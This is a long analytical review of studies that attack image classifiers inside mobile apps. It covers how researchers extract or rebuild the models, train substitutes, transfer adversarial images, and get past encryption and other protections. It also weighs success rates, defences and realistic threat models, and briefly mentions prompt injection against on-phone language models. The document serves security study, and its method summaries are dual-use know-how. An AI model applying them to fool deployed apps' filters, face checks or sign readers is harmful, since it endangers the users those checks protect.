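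They chose the substitute and the attack algorithm by testing them on the fruit app. They used VGG11, the smallest VGG network, for all ten apps because VGG networks had done best in that test. MI-FGSM was the best of the seven algorithms. It is an iterative gradient-sign method with momentum, in which each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. This makes the alteration less specific to the substitute.

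The paper reports that images made on the substitutes succeeded more often than images made on the matching public base model, but it gives two figures for the gap, 36.79 and 27.63 percentage points. The substitutes did better on eight apps and worse on two, so the first figure is probably the average over those eight and the second the average over all ten. The second figure implies a success rate of about 39% for the base-model attack, compared with 67% for the substitutes. The paper reports using the same settings for both attacks, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons available.

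The public collections may have helped the substitutes, because some developers may have trained their models on the same pictures. Cao and colleagues recommend private training data as a defence. Deng and colleagues had far less success with substitutes, but they attacked protected models and defined success more strictly.

The fruit classifier allows a rough comparison of the routes because it was in the 2021 study and Cao and colleagues also attacked it. Zhou and colleagues probably used the same model, but they don't name the app.

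| Where the attacker computes the alteration | Success on the fruit model | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Public base model, 2021 study | 4% on average, 30% for the best algorithm | Different for each algorithm |
| Base model retrained on fruit (Zhou and colleagues) | 4% | 1.0 in total |
| VGG11 trained on the app's answers (Cao and colleagues) | 34% to 71% | 4/255 to 20/255 per value |
| Converted copy of the app's model (Zhou and colleagues) | 99.8% | 1.0 in total |

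Changing every value in a 224-by-224 picture by 4/255 gives a total change of about 6. The VGG11 substitute therefore had at least six times the budget of the converted copy and still did much worse. It did better than the retrained base model, but its larger budget could explain much of that lead.

### Attacking an iPhone app through its Android version

Outsiders can read a model's structure from Apple's Core ML format, but not its weights. In *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, Hu and colleagues got around this by finding the same model in the Android version of the app. They chose ten such pairs, rebuilt the Android models in PyTorch, used them to make adversarial images, and tested those images on the iOS models. The apps had recognised all the original images correctly.

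The images fooled the Android models 72% of the time and the iPhone models 70%, averaged over ten algorithms. (The paper's introduction gives 75% for the iPhone models, but the table of results supports 70%.) Images made on the closest public model succeeded 34% of the time on eight of the pairs, and the researchers found no public model similar enough to use for the other two. The two versions of an app don't need identical models. One bird-identification app used version 17 of its model on Android and version 18 on the iPhone, and the success rate fell only from 78% to 76%.

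Few iPhone models are open to this attack, because developers often use different models on the two systems. Hu and colleagues found Android matches for 332 of 1,883 iPhone models, or 18%. Of these, 270 use the same software on both systems, so an attacker who has the iPhone app's files may not need the Android version. It matters for the other 62, which developers had converted from TFLite to Core ML.

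### Which routes does each protection leave open?

A protection that stops an attacker from rebuilding the model usually also stops them from matching it to a public base, since both require the model file. Training a substitute model on the app's answers is harder to prevent because the app has to give answers to be useful.

| Protection | Rebuilding the model or matching its base | Training on the app's answers |
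|---|---|---|
| None | Open | Open |
| Encrypted model file | Open if the attacker can copy the model from memory | Open |
| Scrambled names in the app's code | Open | Harder to automate |
| Custom operations in the model | Rebuilding often fails; matching may still work | Open |
| Model compiled into machine code | Needs a decompiler | Open |
| Model in secure hardware | Closed for the protected part | Open |
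| Core ML on the iPhone | Rebuilding needs a matching Android model | Open in principle |

Encryption blocks only some attackers, since Deng and colleagues copied nearly half of their hidden models from memory and could still query the rest.

Cao and colleagues say their method suits only apps whose code is not obfuscated, because otherwise they can't find the instructions that call the model. But Wu and colleagues found they could still recognise those instructions by their input and output data types, even when the developer had obfuscated the names. An attacker could also enter pictures through the app's normal screen, though collecting hundreds of answers that way would be slow.

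Unusual software can protect a model too. Of the 800 distinct models Wu and colleagues found, 428 used companies' private systems or software that the researchers couldn't identify. They tested ASTM only on TensorFlow and TFLite models, which make up 251 of the 800. REOM is somewhat more general, since it also converted nine of ten models in the Caffe2 format. But it can't handle models without an ONNX version.

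Secure hardware runs all or part of a model in an isolated area of the phone's processor, where even the operating system can't read it. In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues list this as a defence against model theft, not against adversarial images. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 works published from 2019 to 2025, found that half of the defence papers deal with model theft and none addresses adversarial attacks.

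### Do decompilers remove the last need for the base?

When a developer compiles a model into machine code, the app no longer contains a file that lists the model's layers. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues thought their method would probably not work on models compiled with TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks. Newer tools target compiled models. Huang and colleagues describe REDLC, which works out the type and settings of each operation from the machine code TVM produces, then builds a model that an attacker can retrain. In *NeuroScope*, Wu, Zou and colleagues recover models by observing the compiled program as it runs. They list white-box attacks among their tool's uses, but they built it for small connected devices in general, not for phone apps in particular.

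These tools extend the first route to models that REOM can't convert, but there is still little evidence for phones. The survey presents REDLC as a way to steal models and gives no success rate for adversarial images made on the recovered copies. Small errors in a recovered model might matter little for these images, which often transfer even between separately trained models, but the errors might matter more for a targeted attack.

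An attacker who can read an app's TFLite file no longer needs the public base model. Using it avoids the conversion, but the attack succeeds much less often. The base may still be the easiest choice for the 18 models that REOM couldn't convert, because the attacker can compare the remaining layers even when a few operations are custom. An attacker who can only query the app could build a substitute from a known base, which might reduce the number of answers needed, but Cao and colleagues did well with a VGG network that they hadn't matched to any of the apps.

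The base model could become more useful to attackers as developers protect their own weights better. Huang and colleagues describe TEESlice, a defence that keeps the developer's private additions in secure hardware and runs a public network outside it. An attacker who identified that network could try the original base-model attack, even without access to the private part. Another method in the survey, ArrowMatch, targets language models whose developers disguise the weights before sending them outside the secure hardware. It recovers the private weights by comparing the disguised ones with those of the public pretrained model.

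## Which kinds of app proved most exposed?

Attacks succeeded most often against skin-cancer checkers in both of the early studies that attacked apps through their public base models, with success rates of 57% (Huang and colleagues, 2021) and 94% (Huang and Chen, 2022). But when Zhou and colleagues attacked nine classifiers with the same methods and limits in 2024, a skin-cancer model was among the hardest to fool, so the evidence doesn't support a firm ranking by subject. Nearly all of the evidence concerns apps that sort pictures into categories. Android apps also contain object detectors, face-recognition models and identity-card readers, but no study gives a separate success rate for any of these.

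### What the models do, and which ones researchers attacked

Deng and colleagues sorted the 960 models they found by type of app. Photo and video apps contained 322, entertainment apps 135 and beauty apps 130, together 61% of the total. Finance apps contained 55 and medical apps only 16. Of the 675 models that take pictures as input, 465 classify them, 168 detect objects or read text, 29 change a picture's style and 13 estimate a person's pose.

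Counting models rather than apps exaggerates the share of photo apps, which often contain many models. Half of the iPhone apps in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* had no more than two models, but 14 apps, all photo or video editors, had more than 20, and one of these had 160. Photo and video apps were still the largest category, but they made up only 44 of the 334 apps.

Deng and colleagues also checked by hand what each of their 245 distinct models does, and judged that 20% to 30% perform security-critical tasks. The most common are face recognition, with 23 models, and identity-card recognition, with 14. Three models are for judging road conditions and two are for detecting malware. These four tasks account for 42 models, or 17% of the total, and the paper doesn't name the others. The count of 23 understates how widespread face recognition is, because it includes each file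 only once and many apps share the files from SenseTime and Megvii.

Deng and colleagues report their results by how hard a model was to reach, not by what it does, so nobody knows how often attacks worked on these tasks. The 116 models they defeated could include all 23 face-recognition models or none. Malware detection does have a published rate, but for a different kind of attack, in which the attacker disguises a malicious app instead of altering a picture. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reports that one such method, GenDroid, succeeded 99.12% of the time against Drebin, an Android malware detector.

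The two studies that started from public base models did not test the most common models, the unchanged copies from Google Mobile Vision. An unchanged copy should be easy to attack for anyone who has the original in a trainable form, and one successful alteration might work in hundreds of apps.

### Medical, traffic, money and plant classifiers

Classifiers are the only models with published rates for several subjects. The table covers four ways of making the altered pictures: using the public base model, Huang and Chen's two-class surrogate, a base model retrained for the app's task, or a converted copy of the app's own model. A dash means the study gives no rate.

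| Subject | Public base, 2021 | Two-class surrogate, 2022 | Retrained base, 2024 | Converted copy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 57% | 94% | 3% | 100% |
| Road conditions | 7% | – | – | – |
| Stop signs | – | 76% | – | – |
| Banknotes | – | 56% | – | – |
| Plants | 27% | – | 41% | 100% |
| Flowers | 10% | – | – | – |
| Cassava disease | – | – | 31% | 100% |
| Plant disease | – | – | 2% | 100% |

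The studies used different algorithms, limits and numbers of pictures, so only the figures within a 2024 column are directly comparable.

An app's subject is a poor guide to how exposed it is. With the retrained base, the plant model misread 41% of the pictures and the plant-disease model 2%, although both work on pictures of plants. Traffic apps also differ from one another. Judging by its file name, the 2021 road-conditions model seems to detect potholes, which has little in common with reading signs. The evidence on money apps comes from a single banknote app.

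Pictures made on a converted copy fooled all four of these models almost every time. Pictures with a hundredth of the allowed change still usually fooled the plant model but hardly ever fooled the skin-cancer model. The skin-cancer model therefore tolerates more change, but not enough to protect it from an attacker with a converted copy.

When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong answer at the larger limit, they got it 99.9% of the time from the skin-cancer model and 90% to 96% from the three plant models. Which wrong answer an app gives matters in a skin check, because an app that labels melanoma as another cancer would still send the user to a doctor. With the retrained base, the researchers got their chosen answer on only 4% of the skin-cancer pictures.

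Ordinary errors probably explain part of the 57% from 2021. Zhou and colleagues took some of their nine models from that study, so their skin-cancer model is probably the same file. It was right on only 80.6% of unaltered pictures. A model with that accuracy would misread at least three of ten unaltered pictures about 30% of the time, which fits the suspicion that the 2021 model misread three of its ten pictures before anyone altered them.

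### Object detectors and segmentation models

An object detector draws a box around each thing it recognises and labels it. A segmentation model labels every pixel, for instance to separate a person from the background. The 2021 sample included 18 such models, but the researchers attacked only classifiers.

Huang and Chen's sample of 53 apps included 11 that detect objects and 15 that segment pictures. They report only that their attack defeated 38 apps in total, so its success rate could be anywhere from 42% to 100% for classifiers and from 44% to 100% for the rest. Either group could be much more exposed than the other. Deng and colleagues attacked both classifiers and detectors but also combined the results.

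A single success rate would be hard to interpret for these models because an altered picture might make a detector miss a car, call it a bus or draw the box in the wrong place, each with different consequences. Neither paper specifies which of these errors counts as a success.

### An adult-content filter, a dash cam and a face detector

Deng and colleagues describe three attacks in more detail. One was on a filter for adult pictures, which they found in 19 social and video apps, including one with more than ten million installs. The model classifies pictures as suitable or unsuitable, and the researchers altered a photograph of a dog until the model labelled it unsuitable.

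This is weak evidence that the filter is easy to defeat. It comes from a single picture, and the researchers let each pixel value change by up to 0.14 of the full range, or about 36 brightness steps out of 255. That is more than twice the limit in their main test, which was already high enough for people to notice the changes. The attack also made the filter flag a harmless picture as adult. The researchers are concerned with attackers getting adult pictures past the filter, which would require the opposite error, but they don't report trying to cause it.

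The result for the dash-cam app, which has about a million downloads, is stronger. Its model reports a red, green or yellow traffic light, or none. The researchers queried the model 50,000 times, trained a MobileNet substitute on its answers and used the substitute to make ten altered pictures, each aimed at a particular wrong answer. Eight of the ten also produced the intended wrong answer in the app's model.

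Making a model give a chosen wrong answer is usually much harder than making it give any wrong answer, but the difference is smaller here because there are only three possible wrong answers. If the alterations had caused random errors, about a third of those errors would have been the intended one. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. The paper doesn't report how much the pictures changed.

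The third attack targeted MTCNN, a chain of three small networks that finds faces in a picture. Deng and colleagues found it in 31 apps and attacked it inside one of them. They pasted a 20-by-20-pixel patch over the face and adjusted the patch's pixels for 5,000 rounds. In five of the resulting images, the app no longer detected a face.

They don't say how many images they tried, so the success rate can't be calculated from the five they report. They also don't report covering the same area with a plain patch, which might have hidden some of the faces too. A person would easily see the adversarial patch.

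### Would hiding a face defeat a face check?

Hiding a face from a detector would not normally let anyone log in as someone else. An app that checks faces typically finds the face, tests whether a live person is in front of the camera rather than a photograph or screen, and compares the face with the enrolled one. If the detector finds no face, the app has nothing to compare and should refuse access. The patch could still help someone avoid notice, for example by software that searches pictures for faces.

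An impersonator, by contrast, needs the app to find the face and the recognition model to produce features close to those of one particular person. Passing a liveness test is a separate problem, because an app that detects a picture should reject it even if it matches the right person perfectly.

Deng and colleagues give no success rate for either. Some apps with closed software also required a valid licence or login before running the model, and the researchers couldn't query the models in 35 of these apps. They describe how someone could copy one liveness model that has no such check, from a company called Sensory, but they don't say how often they fooled it.

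The closest evidence on impersonation is the laboratory attack by Wang and colleagues, which made a face-recognition model mistake one person for a specific other person 92.6% of the time. The test involved no Android app and no liveness check, so the 92.6% figure can't be applied to the 23 models in apps.

### Identity cards, bank cards and cheques

No study appears to have reported a success rate for an adversarial attack on an Android app that reads identity cards or bank cards. Deng and colleagues found 14 identity-card models but don't report separate results for them. The 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues lists eight works on adversarial attacks against models on phones but describes none of them as an attack on a document reader. In the nearest Android case, Wu and colleagues attacked a receipt reader with a background of dotted lines, but they measured a fall in the model's confidence,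 not a success rate.

Researchers have fooled software that reads text from images. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) attacked the widely used open-source program Tesseract, but lists transfer to other programs and use in the physical world as limits of the attack. *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (2020) disguised the alterations as watermarks, so people could still read the page but the software read different text. The attack used full knowledge of an open-source model for Chinese, and some of the altered images also fooled Tesseract. The paper notes that photo-based identity checks depend on this kind of software, but it doesn't attack one.

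*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) reports the most realistic test on documents. The researchers licensed software that major US banks use to process cheques, including those that customers deposit by phone, and fooled it on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%). In one example, the software read a $401 cheque as $701 with high confidence.

A cheque states its amount twice, and the researchers counted a success only if the software misread both as the same wrong amount, which probably helps explain the low rate. Identity cards and bank cards often contain similar safeguards, such as check digits, so a single misread character might only cause the app to reject the card. The cheque result doesn't show how often attacks on Android apps would succeed, though, because the researchers attacked software licensed from its makers, could see its confidence score for each answer,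 and didn't use a public base model.

### Which properties of a model go with exposure?

An app model's similarity to its public base matters most when the attacker uses that base unchanged, as in the 2021 attacks, which succeeded more often against more similar models. Similarity predicts success much less well when the attacker retrains a surrogate for the app's task. Huang and Chen had more success attacking the skin-cancer app, whose developer had retrained every base layer, than the traffic-sign app, whose developer had retrained none.

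Similar classes also seem to help the attacker. Huang and Chen use this to explain why their surrogates did much better on stop signs than on aeroplanes. The two targets were almost equally accurate (82.7% and 81.8%), so a difference in accuracy doesn't explain the gap.

As with the flowers, the classes a model confuses may not look alike to a person. The laboratory model confused "stop" most often with "no passing", a sign few drivers would mistake for it. The comparison also uses only one class from each task.

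Deng and colleagues observed that the most easily fooled models generally had many classes (more than ten, for example) and complicated structures with over 100 layers. They don't measure how strong the link is. Part of it may be arithmetic, since any wrong answer counts as a successful attack. If an altered picture made the model guess at random, the attack would succeed half the time against a model with two classes and 99% of the time against one with 100.

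Models with many classes also tend to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and Deng and colleagues may have counted some of those mistakes as successes. Zhou and colleagues did not count such mistakes, and with their smallest changes the easiest model to fool was the one with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It was also the least accurate of the nine, at 71%, so its answers may often have been correct only by a narrow margin. The cassava-disease model, which presumably has only a handful of classes, was still the third easiest to fool, and the dash-cam model has only four classes.

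Readable labels simplify preparing an attack but don't make the model easier to fool. Missing label files stopped Huang and Chen on some apps, but they would not stop an attacker who can work out the labels from the app's code. An attacker who has a converted copy of the model doesn't need labels if the goal is only to change the model's answer, whatever the new answer is.

### Does quantisation make a model harder to fool?

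Quantised models, whose numbers developers have rounded to save space and time, seem slightly harder to fool with most methods. Deng and colleagues found that 238 (41%) of the 587 models they could load outside the apps were quantised, usually with 8-bit numbers. They also made quantised versions of 20 unquantised models from apps and attacked both versions of each with six gradient methods. When the attacks could change each pixel value by at most about five brightness steps, they succeeded 5 to 10 percentage points less often on the quantised versions.

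The researchers attribute this to gradient masking, in which the gradient doesn't show an attacker how to change the input, even though the model is no more robust. Suppose a model rounds an internal value of 3.2 to 3. Raising the value to 3.4 still gives 3, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero. A larger increase, to 3.6, would give 4 and might still change the model's answer.

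One result supports this explanation. Carlini and Wagner's method lost only one or two percentage points, whereas a sturdier model should have resisted every method. Deng and colleagues suggest that this method hardly depends on the model's gradients, but that is doubtful because it normally uses them to search for the smallest change. They also don't explain how they computed gradients for the quantised versions. If they made the altered pictures using the original versions, the drop may only reflect how much an attack weakens when it is transferred from one version to another.

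Quantisation also slowed attacks that used a substitute trained on the model's answers. These attacks needed 32,500 queries to a quantised model to do as well as with 13,333 queries to an unquantised one. The gap shrank with more queries.

Earlier studies disagree about how quantisation affects robustness. Deng and colleagues cite Galloway and colleagues (2017), who found quantised networks more robust, and Bernhard and colleagues (2019), who found that rounding can cancel an alteration. Lin, Gan and Han (2019) reached a different conclusion, but Deng and colleagues give that study less weight because it tested only two networks and rounded the values passed between layers, while app developers mostly round the stored weights. The objection is reasonable, but their own test covers only 20 models, and they don't report how much the effect varied from model to model.

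A drop of 5 to 10 points can change how many models count as defeated. Deng and colleagues used an 80% threshold, so a model fooled on 77% of pictures instead of 85% would no longer count, though the difference is small for an attacker. Quantisation may also offer little protection against someone who rebuilds the model, because the conversion tool by Zhou and colleagues leaves out the rounding that blocks gradients.

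## How much danger to users do the success rates show?

The published success rates show that attackers can make many app models misread pictures, but not how often an attacker could harm a user. Harm needs a chain of events. The attacker has to get an altered picture into the victim's app, the model has to misread it, and the wrong answer has to lead someone to a bad decision:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{delivery}) \times P(\text{misreading, once delivered}) \times P(\text{bad decision, once misread})$$

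The studies measured the middle term, mostly by giving image files directly to a model. No study appears to have measured the other two terms for Android apps.

### Three figures that count different things

| Headline figure | What it counts | Out of | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | Altered pictures | 1,100 pictures, for ten models | The model gives any wrong answer |
| 47.35% | Distinct models | 245 models, from 568 apps | At least one of nine algorithms fools the model on 80% of the pictures |
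| 71.7% | Apps | 53 apps with a fine-tuned public model | Altered pictures deceive the app, with no stated minimum |

The first figure comes from the 2021 study by Huang and colleagues, the second from Deng and colleagues, and the third from Huang and Chen. These figures don't show that attacks became three times stronger between 2021 and 2022. The 2021 results alone would give 10% if we counted how many of the ten models pass the 80% bar, 23% if we counted the pictures the models misread, or 100% if we counted a model as defeated once it misread a couple of pictures.

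The third figure also depends on which apps are in the denominator. The 38 defeated apps are 72% of the 53 with a fine-tuned public model, but only 33% of the 114 with models of their own and 10% of the 394 with any TFLite model.

The two lower percentages count every app that the researchers didn't attack as safe, so they may be too low. If all 61 untested apps among the 114 were vulnerable, the share would be 87% instead of 33%. For the 394 apps, the share could be anywhere from 10% to 96%. The high end isn't far-fetched, because an unchanged copy of a public model should be easier to attack than an adapted one.

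None of the three figures is weighted by how many people use each app. An app with ten million installs counts the same as one with a hundred, so the figures don't measure the share of users at risk.

### How uncertain are results from 10 or 50 pictures?

The success rate in a small test can be far from the true rate. The table gives 95% ranges, calculated with the standard exact method (Clopper-Pearson). Each range excludes only the true rates that would give a result at least as extreme as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time.

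| Result | Where it occurred | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Most algorithms on the fruit model, 2021 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | Best algorithm on the fruit model, 2021 | 7% to 65% |
| 9 of 10 | Best algorithm on the skin-cancer model, 2021 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 28 of 50 | Banknote app, 2022 | 41% to 70% |
| 38 of 50 | Traffic-sign app, 2022 | 62% to 87% |
| 47 of 50 | Skin-cancer app, 2022 | 83% to 99% |

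An attack that works almost a third of the time can still fail ten times in a row. Testing fifty pictures gives a usable but rough estimate, and halving the range of plausible success rates takes about four times as many pictures.

The average of 23% rests on 1,100 altered pictures, but these are not independent tests. They come from 100 originals and ten models, and the models differ far more than the pictures do, with averages from 4% to 57%. Treating the ten models as the sample gives a range of roughly 10% to 35% for MobileNet classifiers in general, compared with about 20% to 25% if all the tests were independent. Even the wider range assumes that the choice of models was as good as random, and the researchers call the ten "representative" without explaining how they picked them.

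The ranges account only for random sampling error. Each of the three app tests from 2022 used pictures of a single class, so the 94% success rate applies only to melanoma, and the app's other diagnoses could be easier or harder to disturb.

### Any wrong answer, or a harmful one?

All three headline figures count any misreading as a success. This is easier than making the model give one chosen wrong answer, since most misreadings produce a different one.

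Suppose a model gives a photograph of a stop sign 10 points for "stop", 8 for "speed limit", 7 for "give way" and 2 for "no entry". Suppose also that an attacker can alter the picture enough to cut the lead of "stop" over any one wrong answer by 4 points. An attack that accepts any wrong answer can succeed with either "speed limit" or "give way", which are only 2 and 3 points behind. An attack that needs "no entry" fails, because that answer is 8 points behind. When a model has dozens of classes, some wrong answer usually scores close to the right one, but it is rarely the one the attacker wants.

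Deng and colleagues note that targeted attacks generally succeed less often, and chose the untargeted kind because it was enough for their measurements.

For a user, the harmful answers lie between these two goals. An app that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit gives the driver dangerous advice, but one that mistakes it for "no entry" still gives the driver a reason to brake. Huang and Chen's 76% success rate on stop signs counts both kinds of error, so it is best read as an upper limit on the rate of dangerous errors under their test conditions.

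### What happens to an altered picture on its way to the model?

An attacker's easiest route is an app that accepts picture files from the phone's gallery. The app decodes the file, shrinks it to the size the model expects and rescales the brightness values. Shrinking can wipe out an alteration, because reducing a 12-megapixel photograph to 224 by 224 pixels merges about 240 pixels into one, and fine changes that brighten some pixels and darken others mostly cancel. An attacker can avoid this by altering a picture that is already 224 by 224 and saving it in a lossless format, so that the model receives almost exactly what the attacker made.

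A picture that passes through a messaging or social app may lose more detail, because such services often shrink pictures and compress them again as JPEG files, which discards fine detail first. Deng and colleagues tested two defences on 20 app models: JPEG compression and pixel deflection, which swaps some pixels for their neighbours. These lowered the success rate by 17.0% on average, but the paper's main text combines the two methods, so the effect of JPEG alone isn't clear. Most of the altered pictures still worked, even though nothing suggests that the researchers had designed them to survive compression.

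Attacking an app through its camera is much harder. The attacker has to put the alteration on a physical object, and the printer, lighting, viewing angle, lens and sensor all change it before the app processes the image. The best-known test is *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio. They printed altered pictures, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to an ImageNet classifier, which still misclassified a large share. They also showed a demonstration app misclassifying printed pictures through a phone's camera. Alterations from the one-step gradient method survived better than those from iterative methods, whose subtler changes were easier to destroy.

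Small alterations can survive printing and photography, but the researchers who measured this cropped and straightened each photograph to match the original picture, which an ordinary app wouldn't do. They also altered the whole picture, including the background, whereas someone who tampers with a road sign controls only the sign. If the sign fills a tenth of the frame, the attacker can influence about 15,000 of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 picture. By the linear reasoning of Goodfellow and colleagues, each value would then have to change about ten times as much to have the same effect on the model. A change of 8 brightness steps would become 80, which anyone could see.

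A moving camera adds another difficulty. The traffic-sign app that Huang and Chen attacked reads a series of video frames, and an alteration that works at one distance may fail at another a second later. None of the studies of Android apps reports a success rate for printed alterations seen through an app's camera.

### Did the app fail, or only its model?

In the 2021 study, Huang and colleagues fed the altered pictures to models extracted from the apps, and Zhou and colleagues also worked with extracted files. These tests show how the model responds, but an app may reject low-confidence answers, combine several frames or run a second check.

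Huang and Chen come closer to showing danger to users, with screenshots of five apps giving wrong answers to altered pictures. They report success rates for three of these apps but don't say whether they ran all 50 pictures through the app or only the few they show. Deng and colleagues checked their attacks on a Google Pixel 2 phone and queried 41 models inside running apps. Cao and colleagues ran every picture through the app's own code for calling the model. Both of these teams controlled the phone and had changed or instrumented the app.

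The surrounding app can also increase the danger. The skin-cancer app gave a reassuring message about a picture its model had failed to recognise, which a test of the extracted model alone would not have revealed.

### Changing the app instead of the picture

One attack alters the app, so the attacker does not have to deliver an altered picture. In *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) inserted code that changes the recorded width, height or rotation of each picture just before the model receives it. The attacker does not change the model or need to know anything about how it works.

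The researchers collected 1,046 apps from Google Play and found 517 that used TFLite, of which 320 relied on ML Kit, Google's kit of ready-made models. They report successfully attacking 81.56% of the 320, which is the share of apps into which they managed to insert the code (261). It doesn't measure how many pictures were misread or how many apps were shown to fail. They write that most of the apps they tested from a random selection stopped working properly, but they give no count. The paper shows the effect in two apps, where face detection and the separation of a person from the background stopped working after a change of rotation. They measured the other effect, slower answers, in Google's sample code instead of a published app.

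The victim has to install the altered app, which the researchers expect attackers to offer through third-party app stores that seldom check for tampering. An attacker whose app is installed has little need to confuse a model, because they could replace the message on the screen or copy the user's pictures. The study shows that an app's handling of pictures is easy to sabotage, but the danger it describes is already familiar from other altered apps.

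### Who would attack whom?

Many of the apps in these studies have no obvious attacker, because users take the photos themselves, for example of a mole on their skin or a plant in their garden. An outsider would have to alter the photo between the camera and the model, which means controlling the phone.

In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues mainly doubt that attackers can control the model's input, which they call "a strong and less practical assumption". They also judge that manipulating inputs or repackaging apps already on users' phones would be impractical for attackers and detectable.

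The assessment has some credibility because Yujin Huang, the survey's first author, also led the 2021 and 2022 attacks. The 2021 paper warned that attacks on models in apps for medical or driving use "will be a disaster for users". However, the survey's argument is based on how apps work, not on measurements of how often attackers can reach a victim. The argument is also weaker for apps that process pictures from strangers.

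Content filters are the clearest example. The sender chooses the picture, while the filter protects the recipient or the service. Deng and colleagues point out that a sender could switch off the filter in their own copy of a social or video app, but the company's server or the recipient's phone might still catch the picture. They also note that many apps now check for tampering. Sending an altered picture doesn't require tampering with the app, and if the recipient's app uses the same model file, the sender can test the picture on their own copy first.

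An attacker who can test pictures freely can keep trying until one works, then send only that one. This takes about four attempts on average at a success rate of 23%, and about 25 at 4%. If any of several pictures will do, the success rate measures the attacker's effort more than the recipient's risk. The rate matters much more when the attacker has to use one particular picture.

Shared pictures could also mislead people who have no filter to protect them. Someone might send a photograph of a poisonous plant, altered so that the recipient's plant app names a harmless one. This would work only if the recipient checked that file instead of the plant itself, and if the app's wrong answer was a harmless plant rather than another poisonous one.

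Attacks on road sign recognition could have the worst consequences. Deng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put an adversarial stop sign or red light on a car, so that the driver behind gets a false warning from a dash-cam app. One sign could affect every passing user of the app, and the attacker needs no access to anyone's phone. However, they tested the attack only on ten altered picture files, not on a road. Drivers can also see the road, so a false alert causes harm only if a driver trusts the phone over what they see.

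Users who can't check an app's answer themselves are more exposed. A person with impaired vision might use a banknote app to guard against being cheated, and a dishonest customer or shopkeeper would have a motive to fool the app and could hand over an altered note. But the published attack altered a picture of a 500-rupee note, and a cheat would have to alter a real note so that it still fooled the app through a camera.

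Attacks with altered pictures are therefore most plausible against filters and other automatic checks, where the attacker chooses the picture and it is sent as a file. These attacks threaten the people the checks protect, and the attacker may well be a user of the app. The success rate against the skin-cancer app is among the highest in the literature, but an outsider has almost no way to attack that kind of app.

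### What has changed since 2021?

The apps that Deng and colleagues tested date from 2020 and 2021, and those in the 2021 study must be from 2020 or earlier. No study appears to have repeated either measurement on current Android apps. The nearest equivalents are *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, which tested ten pairs of iPhone and Android models in 2023, and the 2024 work by Zhou and colleagues, which used apps from 2021 and 2022.

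Zhou and colleagues argue that the earlier findings may understate the harm, because the first attacks had to work without the gradients of the app's own model. Their conversion tool raises the attack success rate but does not make the attacks easier to deliver.

Some apps have improved their protection. Deng and colleagues reported the flaws they found to the companies, received one confirmation and later found four of the flaws fixed in newer versions. They warn that this doesn't show a general trend. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report extracting models from 403 Google Play apps, changing them and rebuilding the apps, with success in 327 cases (81%). They did this to add watermarks, hidden behaviour that lets an owner recognise a stolen copy. The result shows that many model files remain easy to reach and modify, but it doesn't show that the models misread altered pictures.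 The apps may also be out of date, even though the paper was published in 2025.

The attack studies report success rates almost entirely for classifiers, but apps also use AI for other vision tasks. *LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) looked for AI features in Google Play apps published between 2019 and 2023. Computer vision accounted for 55% of the AI components it identified, and object detection was the most common single task, at 25%. Although the count includes online services as well as models on phones, it suggests that the attack studies have left out a large part of what apps do with pictures.

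Since November 2021, TensorFlow has also supported training on the phone, so that an app can adapt its model to its user. Deng and colleagues found no model that used the feature, but pointed out that it would help attackers. A model that can learn on the phone has to compute gradients there, which the older model files could not do.

The largest change is that generative models, which write text or produce pictures, now run on the phone itself. The 2026 survey cites the small versions of Google's Gemma 4 as an example. Some apps supply their own model, while others call one that Android provides. *Less Is More* (2026), a case study of adding small language models to an Android app, found that Android's built-in model was available only on selected high-end phones. The app's developers chose LiteRT-LM, Google's software for running a language model they choose themselves, partly because it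 gave them full control over the prompts.

Android's built-in model would make the early studies harder to repeat. An app that uses it does not need to include a model file, so a search of app packages would miss the app. Many apps would also share this one model, so a weakness in it could affect them all.

The old success measure, which counts how often a classifier picks the wrong label from a fixed list, doesn't fit generative models well either, because they can answer in any words. Huang and colleagues list different dangers for these models, such as hidden instructions in the material they read (prompt injection) and the disclosure of private information. They also warn that if a model can operate other apps, misleading input could set off actions the user never authorised. The survey gives no success rates for these attacks and leaves the study of them on phones to future research.

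## What lowers the success rate, and do apps use it?

A developer can hide a model, which makes an attack harder to prepare, or make the model itself harder to fool. Deng and colleagues extracted models from 13 of 70 apps that protected them, compared with 241 of 246 that didn't. When they retrained 20 app models to resist altered pictures, the average success rate of their attacks fell from 93% to 55%. They found no sign that any of the apps they examined used a defence against altered pictures.

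Each measure interrupts a different step of an attack, and most leave the attacker another way to proceed.

| Measure | Step it interrupts | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted model file | Reading the model | Copy it from memory or query the app |
| Renamed layers | Matching the model to its base | Compare the layers' shapes and weights |
| Hidden label file | Choosing a class to attack | Find the labels in the app's code or on its screen |
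| Proprietary format | Running the model outside the app | Query it inside the app |
| Licence or login check | Querying the model | Register as a user or forge a licence |
| Protected hardware | Copying the model from memory | Query the app |
| Adversarial training | Finding a small change that works | Make a larger change |
| Input transformation | Getting the change to the model intact | Design a change that survives |
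| Detection | Getting the app to accept the picture | Design a change that the detector misses |

### How well does hiding the model work?

Encryption makes a model file unreadable without a key, but the app needs that key to use the model. Deng and colleagues found two apps that stored their keys as readable text in their code, and a third that contained both encrypted and unencrypted copies of the same model. Of the 23 apps they counted with encrypted models, ten used AES, a strong standard cipher, but five used only simple operations on the bits.

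The two extraction rates, 19% for protected apps and 98% for the rest, show that protection usually stopped the researchers' tool. It failed on 57 protected apps. In 23 of these, the developers had scrambled the text that the tool searches for, and the researchers think they could still find the model by watching the app run. They considered the other 34, which used encryption, much harder. (That number doesn't fit their count of 23 apps with encrypted models, so the categories are unreliable.)

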